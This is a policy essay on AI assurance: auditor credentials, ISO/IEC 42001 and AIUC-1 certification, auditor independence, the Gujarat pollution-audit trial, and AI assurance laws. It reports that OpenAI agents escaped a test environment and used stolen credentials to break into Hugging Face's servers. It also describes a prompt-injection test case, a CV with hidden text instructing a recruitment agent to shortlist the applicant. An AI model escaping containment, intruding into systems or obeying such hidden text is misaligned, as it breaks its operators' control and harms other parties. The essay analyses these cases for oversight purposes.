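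It still thought a regulated professional body would be premature. Nobody had settled which skills the profession would require, or where its boundaries with data science and cyber security would lie.

*Going pro*, a July 2025 paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025. Nearly all of them wanted some form of certification or accreditation. They agreed that assurance requires technical, legal and risk management knowledge, and they preferred teams of specialists because one person is unlikely to have deep expertise in all three. This complicates schemes that certify individuals, because an employer that sees one certified auditor on a proposal can't tell whether anyone else on the team can do the statistics.

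They had other doubts about certificates:

- **Buyers may not be able to judge them.** One interviewee said that some certifications "just look nice" while others imply real capability, and that it's hard to know which. BABL AI and ForHumanity, for example, each certify auditors through their own training programmes.
- **Experienced auditors may not bother.** If they already have plenty of clients, only newcomers will take the exam, and the certificate could become a sign of inexperience.
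- **Skills go out of date.** One interviewee described the methods for evaluating AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.
- **A general certificate can cause overconfidence.** Its holder may approve a medical or financial system without knowing the risks of that sector.

The institute recommends separate certification tracks in areas such as technical testing, law and risk management, and auditors could add tracks over time. It also wants standards for particular sectors and types of system. It mentions toxicologists, who recertify every five years, as a model for renewal. That seems far too slow for AI, since an auditor who qualified in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would not have to recertify until December 2026.

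The interviewees disagreed about who should run certification, and many suggested their own organisations. Fifteen people with a stake in the outcome can't settle the question, and the institute describes its evidence as partial. Their doubts about certification are more persuasive than their suggestions about who should run it, because several of them criticised a scheme they would gain from.

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, published in March 2026, gives priority to a skills framework and professional standards, as the UK government does, but focuses more on what happens after an assurer qualifies. It recommends that oversight bodies regularly reassess members' competence, investigate complaints and publish the outcome of disciplinary cases. It also recommends that they keep public registers, though employers would learn little from these if no one were ever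 removed.

However, before a professional body can discipline an auditor for botching the CV tool's bias test, it needs to see the test and perhaps the supplier's records. Partnership on AI suggests that membership agreements could give the body access to client information. Clients who already hesitate to show their systems to an assurer may object to giving a second outsider access. The report also proposes requiring assurers to carry professional indemnity insurance once the insurance market is mature enough. Insurers would first need a way to tell careful assurers from careless ones.

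### What the British consortium is doing

The UK government launched its consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names Emma McGuigan as chair and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, as vice-chair. The other core organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The remaining members are two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. The consortium has an initial term of one year.

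BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in that time:

- a framework of skills and competencies, with routes in from fields such as cyber security and internal audit
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration
- requirements for assurers' access to information
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' schemes
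- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether to certify or register its members

Work on the first three was under way by September, according to techUK. A voluntary code can guide conscientious auditors, but careless auditors face no penalty for ignoring it. BCS expects that a professional register will probably be needed to show which auditors follow the code. Removal would then be a penalty, if buyers check the register.

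BCS has long favoured this approach, and its earlier report on AI ethics called for chartered or registered status for people whose AI work has a high impact on others. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in September that four in five members wanted recognised ethics training or certification, though people who join a professional body presumably like credentials more than most. BCS also awards chartered status, so it could end up running part of the system it is helping to design, as could UKAS and BSI. The three aren't neutral judges of which scheme is best, but excluding them would leave out much of Britain's experience with such schemes.

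### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Firms can already get their AI management certified under ISO/IEC 42001, without waiting for the consortium. The standard requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects, and correct problems. A certificate means that an auditor found a system for doing this in the part of the organisation named on the certificate. Certifiers can sell these certificates with or without accreditation.

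ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard published in July 2025, applies to the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements, including for the competence of audit teams, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier is fit to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

UKAS's pilot for accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers was still running in September 2025. In the US, the accreditation body ANAB had granted its first accreditation for the standard a year earlier, according to Sensiba, a US audit firm. A buyer can use CertCheck, UKAS's online directory, to see whether a British certifier is now accredited. A certifier may be accredited only for other standards, so the buyer also needs to check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

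Even an accredited certificate leaves a lot of room for poor work. A supplier could count as having assessed the CV tool's effects whether it filled in a template in an afternoon or interviewed disabled applicants and tested the tool on hundreds of their CVs. An auditor interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that a firm could meet some of the standard's criteria with "the littlest amount" of effort or "an enormous amount". The standard also lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a supplier could follow its procedures faithfully and still accept a gap between groups of applicants that an employer would reject.

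Other interviewees thought the standard was so general that two assurers in the same industry might interpret it differently. Some saw even imperfect standards as progress, while others feared that firms would settle for symbolic compliance. Both could be right, since a supplier that has never assigned responsibility for its models may improve a lot by preparing for certification, while a better-run competitor may get the same certificate after changing almost nothing.

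### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, goes further by testing the AI system. It was created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for AI agents. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. Under a partnership with Schellman, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence. The tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. For a recruitment agent, one scenario could be a CV with hidden text instructing the agent to shortlist the applicant.

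In 2026, AIUC and the American accountancy body AICPA announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountancy firm reports on a service company's controls, such as who can open customers' files and how staff approve software changes. Many business customers already ask for one. SOC 2 wasn't designed to show whether an AI agent would obey hidden instructions in a CV, so AIUC-1 complements it.

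Some companies earn all three credentials. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes one, Fieldguide, a software company whose agents work on audits and similar engagements.

| Credential | What it examines | Who issues it | Who vouches for the issuer or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body | An accreditation body such as UKAS or ANAB, if the certifier has accreditation |
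| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | An accountancy firm | The accountancy profession, under AICPA's rules |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's behaviour and the safeguards around it | AIUC | AIUC, which accredits the auditors itself |

AIUC-1 is the most direct test of the three but has the least outside supervision. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and decides who may audit. Buyers have no equivalent of UKAS to ask whether AIUC is competent.

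Quarterly retesting is clearly better than an annual check. Suppose an update gives an agent a fault at a random point in the year. If every test catches the fault, it lasts six months on average with annual tests and six weeks with quarterly ones. If each test has only a 50% chance of catching it, the averages rise to 18 months and four and a half months.

AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba. This avoids fixing a method too early, but buyers need to know which version an agent passed, because two agents certified six months apart could have passed different tests.

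Large corporate customers strongly influence the AIUC-1 standard. KPMG, whose US firm has had one of its own agents certified, says that more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies belong to the AIUC-1 consortium. These leaders have good reason to care about leaks and hijacked agents, but they may worry less about an agent quietly rejecting a qualified applicant. An employer should therefore ask which scenarios tested for unfair treatment. It should also ask how many agents fail, because a certificate that every agent gets doesn't help anyone choose between them.

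### Measuring the assurers

None of these credentials directly shows how often an assurer reaches the right answer. In other industries, an organiser checks this by sending identical samples to several testing laboratories and comparing their results. An organiser could test AI assurers the same way by giving each one a copy of the same CV tool.

Simple agreement between assurers can be misleading. Suppose two assurers examine the same 50 tools, each passes 80% of them, and they reach the same verdict on 40. That sounds good, but two assurers who passed 80% of tools at random would agree on 34 of the 50:

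- Agreement expected by chance: 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%
- Agreement beyond chance: (80% − 68%) ÷ (100% − 68%) = 0.375

The second figure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A kappa of 0.375 would be a poor result for assurers, whose clients pay for reliable judgements. Two assurers can also agree and both be wrong, so the organiser should plant known faults in some of the tools and count how many each assurer finds.

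The new Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL announced in January 2026, is meant to improve measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026, according to DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). DSIT awarded it to NPL without a competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative. The work includes research on evaluation methods and help for companies that want to validate new assurance products and services. The published targets are modest: at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total.

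It is unclear how much money is left for anyone besides NPL's centre. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) says the government's £11 million fund pays for research, pilots and prototypes, with a focus on highly capable AI. NPL calls its centre a cornerstone of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* says the centre forms part of the £11 million. But the minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed the fund and the centre as separate measures in a written answer to the UK Parliament in March 2026. The contract notice doesn't mention the fund.

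If the centre's £10.5 million comes out of the £11 million, only £500,000 remains for other projects. If the two are separate, the government has committed £21.5 million. A start-up with an idea for testing recruitment agents would want to know which is true before spending weeks on an application.

### Questions to put to an assurer

For now, an employer that wants an audit of its CV tool has to do much of this checking itself. It could ask each assurer:

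1. Who will do the work, and what similar systems have they tested? The people who win the contract may not be the ones who run the tests. Someone on the team should understand hiring and disability as well as statistics.
2. Who issued your credentials, and what do they cover? An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the assurer's own organisation doesn't show that its staff can measure bias.
3. Who could take those credentials away? The employer should look for a public register and a complaints procedure, and ask whether the issuer has ever removed anyone.
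4. Which criteria and methods will you use, and when did you last change them? A recent change isn't always an improvement, but the assurer should be able to explain it.
5. How many faults do you find when someone else has planted them? Many assurers won't have a figure. One that does has better evidence of competence than a certificate can provide.
6. Will an AI model score any of the results? If so, the employer should ask how many of its scores people checked, and how often they disagreed with it.
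7. What will your report leave out? The employer needs the answer before it compares prices, because a cheap audit may simply cover less.
8. Who will review the findings before you issue them? The reviewer should be outside the team that did the tests. The assurer should also disclose any business ties to the tool's supplier.
9. What happens if you miss something serious? The employer should ask to see the assurer's professional indemnity policy and check whether it excludes claims that involve AI.

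## Keeping a paid assurer independent

Even a competent assurer needs to keep its client. The supplier of the CV tool normally chooses and pays the assurer, decides what it will examine, and can replace it the following year. The supplier may also decide who sees the report. Under these conditions, an assurer can give employers a misleading picture even if its report contains no lies.

### How a client can shape an honest finding

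Suppose disabled applicants pass the CV tool at 88% of the rate for equally qualified applicants, just below an agreed minimum of 90%. Careful assurers will get slightly different answers because they use different CVs and methods, and perhaps one in four would honestly measure 90% or more. A supplier that picks its assurer at random has a 25% chance of a pass. If it asks five assurers for a trial run and hires the one with the best result, the chance that at least one passes the tool is:

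1 − 0.75^5 = 76%

None of the five has done anything wrong, but an employer who sees only the winning report can't tell that the supplier shopped around.

The supplier can also influence the result by limiting the scope, for example by asking for tests only on the jobs its tool does well. Desai points out that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement.

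Who pays an auditor matters most in borderline decisions. An auditor testing a hiring tool, for example, has to decide whether an unusual CV is a fair test case, and whether a failure still counts after the engineers say they have fixed it. If the supplier provides a third of the auditor's income, the auditor may give it the benefit of the doubt each time. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes similar ties in frontier AI. Some assessors used to work for AI companies and still own shares that they can't yet sell, and others may hope for a job at a company they assess.

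Clients' power to replace their assurers affects the whole market, because it can shift work to lenient assurers even if no assurer changes its standards. Suppose strict assurers lose 30% of their clients each year and lenient ones lose 10%. If each group starts with 100 clients and finds no new ones, after five years the strict assurers have 17 clients and the lenient ones have 59, so the lenient ones do more than three quarters of the remaining audits.

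A supplier that controls publication can commission two audits and publish only the more favorable one. Frontier developers also have leverage over evaluators, because evaluators need the developer's permission to see the next model before its release.

### Enron and the credit rating agencies

The best-known warning is the case of Enron, a US energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. According to the Cato Institute, a US think tank, a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents related to Enron, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

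Andersen's audit of Enron failed badly, but one case isn't enough to tell how much the consulting fees Enron paid it contributed. Andersen would have wanted to keep its audit fees too, and other auditors with similar ties to their clients didn't end up in court.

Credit ratings allow a better comparison, because some agencies charge the company they rate while others charge investors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research that compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. That fits the theory that payment by the rated company biases ratings, although the companies with the most business to offer may also differ in other ways.

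### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues' own study is much stronger evidence, because they assigned changes in the auditors' incentives at random. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause serious pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and sends a report to the state regulator.

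The system already had safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

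The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
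- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also back-checked factories under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
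| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have invented readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new system, so the improvement can't be due simply to better auditors joining the scheme. The result also suggests that certification, which all these firms had, does little when an auditor has good reason to please the client.

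About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of it. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations.

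The size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the fall, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The researchers give reasons to believe the extreme readings are genuine. They also tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

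### What carries over to AI

An AI assurer that needs repeat business clearly has the same conflict of interest as a pollution auditor. Both have a reason to be lenient, and better training won't remove it. It is less clear which of the pollution-audit reforms to copy for AI, because Duflo and colleagues tested them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't introduce them at random.

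They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could pay the auditor on the side if there were no back-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win clients if they weren't assigned at random. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund might therefore achieve much less than the trial did.

Back-checks could be easier for AI in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a supplier can save the exact version of the CV tool the assurer tested, and a second assurer can run the same CVs through it. If repeating an audit in full cost £50,000 and a scheme repeated one audit in five, the repeats would add £10,000 to the average cost of an audit. Rerunning saved tests would cost much less, but it would not reveal that the first assurer had chosen poor tests.

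The harder problem is deciding what counts as an error. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had legal limits and standard ways to measure each pollutant. Two AI assurers may disagree because one was lenient, or because they defined "equally qualified" differently. A bonus for matching the second assurer's result could then reward agreement instead of accuracy. A scheme would have to define the measure first, which is feasible for a bias ratio but much harder for a claim that a frontier model isn't dangerous.

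Gujarat also had more certified auditors willing to take part than the trial needed, whereas qualified AI assurers are scarce. A random draw could assign a specialist in medical images to check a recruitment tool. Drawing only from assurers with the right skills would help, but in a narrow field that might leave only two to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI assurance, since AIDX spent ten days just getting to know JobStreet's feature.

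Most importantly, Gujarat's audits were compulsory and went to a regulator that acted on them. In the year before the trial, the regulator cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories that later submitted audits. A supplier that buys a voluntary audit can ignore an unfavourable finding or choose not to have another. Unless customers or the law require AI audits, making them more honest may therefore lead to fewer audits rather than better tools.

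### Comparing the remedies

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Each of the usual remedies leaves the client with some power.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What the client can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing ties | Readers can discount a report from an assurer with a stake in the client | Choose, pay and replace the assurer as before |
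| Banning assurers from checking their own advice | The assurer has no consulting fees from the client to protect, and no work of its own to defend | Threaten to take the audit elsewhere |
| Rotation | The assurer has less to lose by upsetting the client in its final year | Choose a lenient successor |
| Pooled funding | The client can't withhold the fee | Limit the scope, the access or what the assurer publishes |
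| Assignment by a third party | The client can't shop around | Stay out of a voluntary scheme |
| Protected publication | The client can't bury the report | Choose an assurer that is unlikely to find much |

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, and an employer can ask for it today. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, notes that AI audits can cover different questions, so readers need to know the terms of engagement and the method. Disclosure will help a bank's risk team more than a recruitment manager, who may not know how much less to trust a report when the assurer also sells advice to the supplier.

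After Enron, US lawmakers restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. They also created a board to decide who may audit listed companies, and to investigate and fine auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress didn't adopt it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. A ban on assurers checking their own advice would be easy to justify for AI, but many small assurers rely partly on consulting income, so a ban could leave each client with fewer assurers to choose from.

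Rotation, which requires companies to change auditors periodically, looks like a weak safeguard on its own. Britain requires it for listed companies, and Koivula and Tlaie want it for frontier AI. But in Gujarat, where auditors could work for the same factory for only three years, false reporting was still widespread. An auditor that has to leave one factory still needs the next one to hire it.

The client could also remain the payer but lose the ability to make payment depend on the result. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. Similarly, the supplier of a CV tool could pay the whole fee before testing starts. This is simple and costs nothing extra, but the assurer would still hope for next year's contract.

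Koivula and Tlaie propose a larger change for general-purpose AI, a fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on such AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The plan relies on companies to keep contributing to a fund whose assessments may embarrass them. It would also need a different formula for small suppliers, since 0.05% of a £2 million development budget is only £1,000 towards the price of the £50,000 audit.

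An insurer could also choose the assurer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals for state-approved verifiers because developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, and suggests compulsory liability insurance instead. Insurers would then lose their own money if they misjudged a risk, but they would still lack tests that predict claims.

Protected publication applies to findings that an assurer has already reached. A contract could let the assurer publish after a fixed period, allow the supplier to remove only security details and personal data, and require the report to mark each removal. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

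Independence does not fix an assessment that has the wrong scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center also mentions proposals to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, where they could spend months working beside the people whose decisions they have to criticise.

### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

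The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these remedies. The federation, a US non-profit that works on science policy, published the proposal on 28 September. It makes four recommendations:

1. Congress should create a clearinghouse through which the federal government would oversee AI auditing firms.
2. Auditors should have to meet minimum standards to become accredited.
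3. Fees from companies that opt in should finance the system and help new auditing firms enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse, rather than the developer, should assign an auditor to each audit.

The federation says that AI safety claims still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outsiders they select. This is slightly overstated, since bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, but it fairly describes the commercial market. The White House accord, announced the next day, left developers free to choose their evaluators and didn't define who counts as independent.

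Assigning auditors is the most valuable part of the plan because it removes their incentive to build a reputation for leniency. Helping new firms also matters, since choosing at random among three auditors would achieve little if they all depended on the same few developers. The Gujarat trial suggests the clearinghouse should also set fees high enough to pay for proper testing and have someone repeat a sample of the tests. Otherwise, an assigned auditor could do less work for the same money.

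The opt-in fee is harder to defend. A developer with something to hide can stay out, and one that joins can threaten to leave after a bad report. Even in Gujarat, where factories risked closure if they didn't submit an audit, about 30% of them didn't, often because they claimed to be exempt. An opt-in scheme could still work if large customers refused to accept audits from outside it, but supporters of the plan would then need to persuade buyers as well as developers.

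In its case for a clearinghouse, the federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors instead of relying on agencies to do the testing. But the clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. An administration could use it to send a hostile auditor to a developer it wanted to punish, or a friendly one to a developer it liked. Choosing auditors at random from a published list of qualified ones would make this harder.

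### OpenAI's dismissals and METR

Even an assurer that the client can't choose, underpay or silence depends on the client's staff to explain what happened. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how this can become a problem. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

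On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but gave no further details. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

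The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further explanation. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

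These accounts don't settle who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the secrets went to an evaluator it had invited in. Korbak's account is about how he communicated with METR and doesn't establish that OpenAI objected to the contact itself. In Chan's reporting, neither side claims that OpenAI changed METR's findings, which had been public for about six weeks.

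The dispute could still affect the next investigation. Suppose ten engineers know of a fault, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 89% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.8^10). If a colleague's dismissal makes the engineers cautious and each one's chance of mentioning the fault falls to 5%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it falls to 40%. This could happen even if the dismissal was justified, because the other engineers don't know exactly what their colleague did wrong.

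An access agreement could help here by naming the staff who may speak to the evaluator and the kinds of material they may share. An engineer who is unsure whether something may be shared should be able to get a quick written decision from someone outside the team under investigation, and the evaluator should be told whenever the answer is no. Pooled funding and random assignment wouldn't help, because the engineers work for the developer no matter who pays the evaluator.

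## Designing a legal requirement for assurance

A developer that dislikes an access agreement can refuse to sign it. A legislature can remove that option, but then it has to decide most of what a supplier and its assurer would otherwise negotiate. If it wanted to require bias audits of CV tools, for example, it would face eight choices:

1. Who needs a check? A size threshold spares small suppliers, whose tools may be just as biased.
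2. Against what? The law can set a maximum gap between groups, point to a standard, or let each supplier write its own policy.
3. How often? A yearly audit is easy to enforce, but the tool may change a week later.
4. By whom? The supplier could check itself, hire anyone it likes, or have to use an approved body.
5. With what access? Without a legal right to the logs, the assurer gets what the supplier offers.
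6. What does the public see? A published report helps employers compare tools, and may also reveal trade secrets.
7. What follows a bad result? It could mean a fine, a ban on sales or nothing at all.
8. Does a pass protect the supplier in court?

The EU, Illinois, California and Virginia have passed laws on AI assurance, and six AI companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The two tables compare them.

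| | Who needs a check | Against what | How often | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, or in regulated products | The Act's requirements, for example on data, accuracy and human oversight | Before sale and after any substantial change | The supplier or an approved outside body, depending on the system |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest frontier developers | The Act and the developer's own safety framework | Yearly from 2028 | Any competent third party without a financial interest |
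| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Criteria for assessors, due by 1 January 2028 | No rule | State-designated bodies for those who want one; registered auditors only for some audits from 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Under study | No rule | Under study |
| White House accord | Six signatories | The company's own controls | No rule | An internal team and an external auditor |

| | Access | Publication | After a bad result | Protection in court |
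|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Outside bodies get documents and data, and the model itself as a last resort | A database entry for most listed uses | No sale until fixed; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Everything reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report | No automatic penalty; up to $1 million for a first breach of the Act | None |
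| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No rule | A register of auditors | Auditors can lose their status | A court may take the audit into account |
| Virginia HB 797 | No rule | No rule | No rule | None |
| White House accord | No rule | No duty to publish the audit | A board committee sees that the company fixes the problem | None |

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

Under the AI Act, a supplier must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system in the EU. Article 43 makes the choice of assessor depend on the system:

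- **Listed uses other than biometrics**, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring: the supplier assesses the system itself.
- **Biometric systems**, such as facial recognition: the supplier may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose) or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved.
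- **AI in products that already need an outside check**, such as many medical devices and lifts: the supplier follows the existing procedure for the product, which usually involves a notified body.

The CV tool is in the first group, so no outsider has to assess it. The supplier confirms that its quality management meets the Act, compares the tool's technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds a CE mark, which an employer could easily mistake for an independent assessor's approval. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to recruitment tools.

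A notified body has access to much more than an employer does. It can examine the training and test data and run its own tests. It can inspect the model's parameters only if it gives reasons and all other checks have proved insufficient. Its certificates for biometric systems last at most four years.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The July 2026 amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, largely because the European standards bodies had not finished the standards that suppliers were supposed to follow.

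General-purpose models have separate rules. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and finds nobody qualified. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days, which is close to the four-week rule Soder and Oueslati proposed.

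### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had transparency and safety rules for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

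The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. From 2028 these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight, so it does not cover unfair hiring.

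The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, which includes following its own framework. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address but sets no minimum for most of them. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and another promises to withhold only a model that could guide the novice through every step. Both can pass their audits, although the second's promise is much weaker. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail but need not comment on whether its risk thresholds are sensible.

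The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but there is no accepted equivalent for frontier safety. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier safety, but doesn't need approval from a state body. The developer may pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

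The access rules are stronger. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read material on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy, so the developer has some control over what its regulators read.

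An employee who talks to the auditor may have less protection than one who goes to the authorities. The Act protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues. That list does not include the auditor. If a dispute like the one at OpenAI arose in Illinois, this section of the Act might not help an engineer whose employer objected to them talking to the auditor.

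A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs at least $1 million, so the first fine would be no more than the cost of such an audit. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity than about the first fine.

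### California's register and Virginia's study

California began by regulating the assessors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the law, which the governor approved on 9 September. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that the agency will designate as having expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants will have to submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cyber security.

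No company has to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The working groups that help the agency identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The engineers know the systems best, but they may prefer criteria that their employers already meet.

A companion law, AB 1405, is more binding. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. People will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules because they already have a regulator.

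The register's scope is narrower than its name suggests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes minimum standards for audits under state statutes. SB 813 similarly defines a covered audit as one that examines controls a company needs to comply with state law. A bias audit of the CV tool might count if it were meant to show compliance with California's discrimination law, but perhaps not if the supplier only wanted to persuade a customer.

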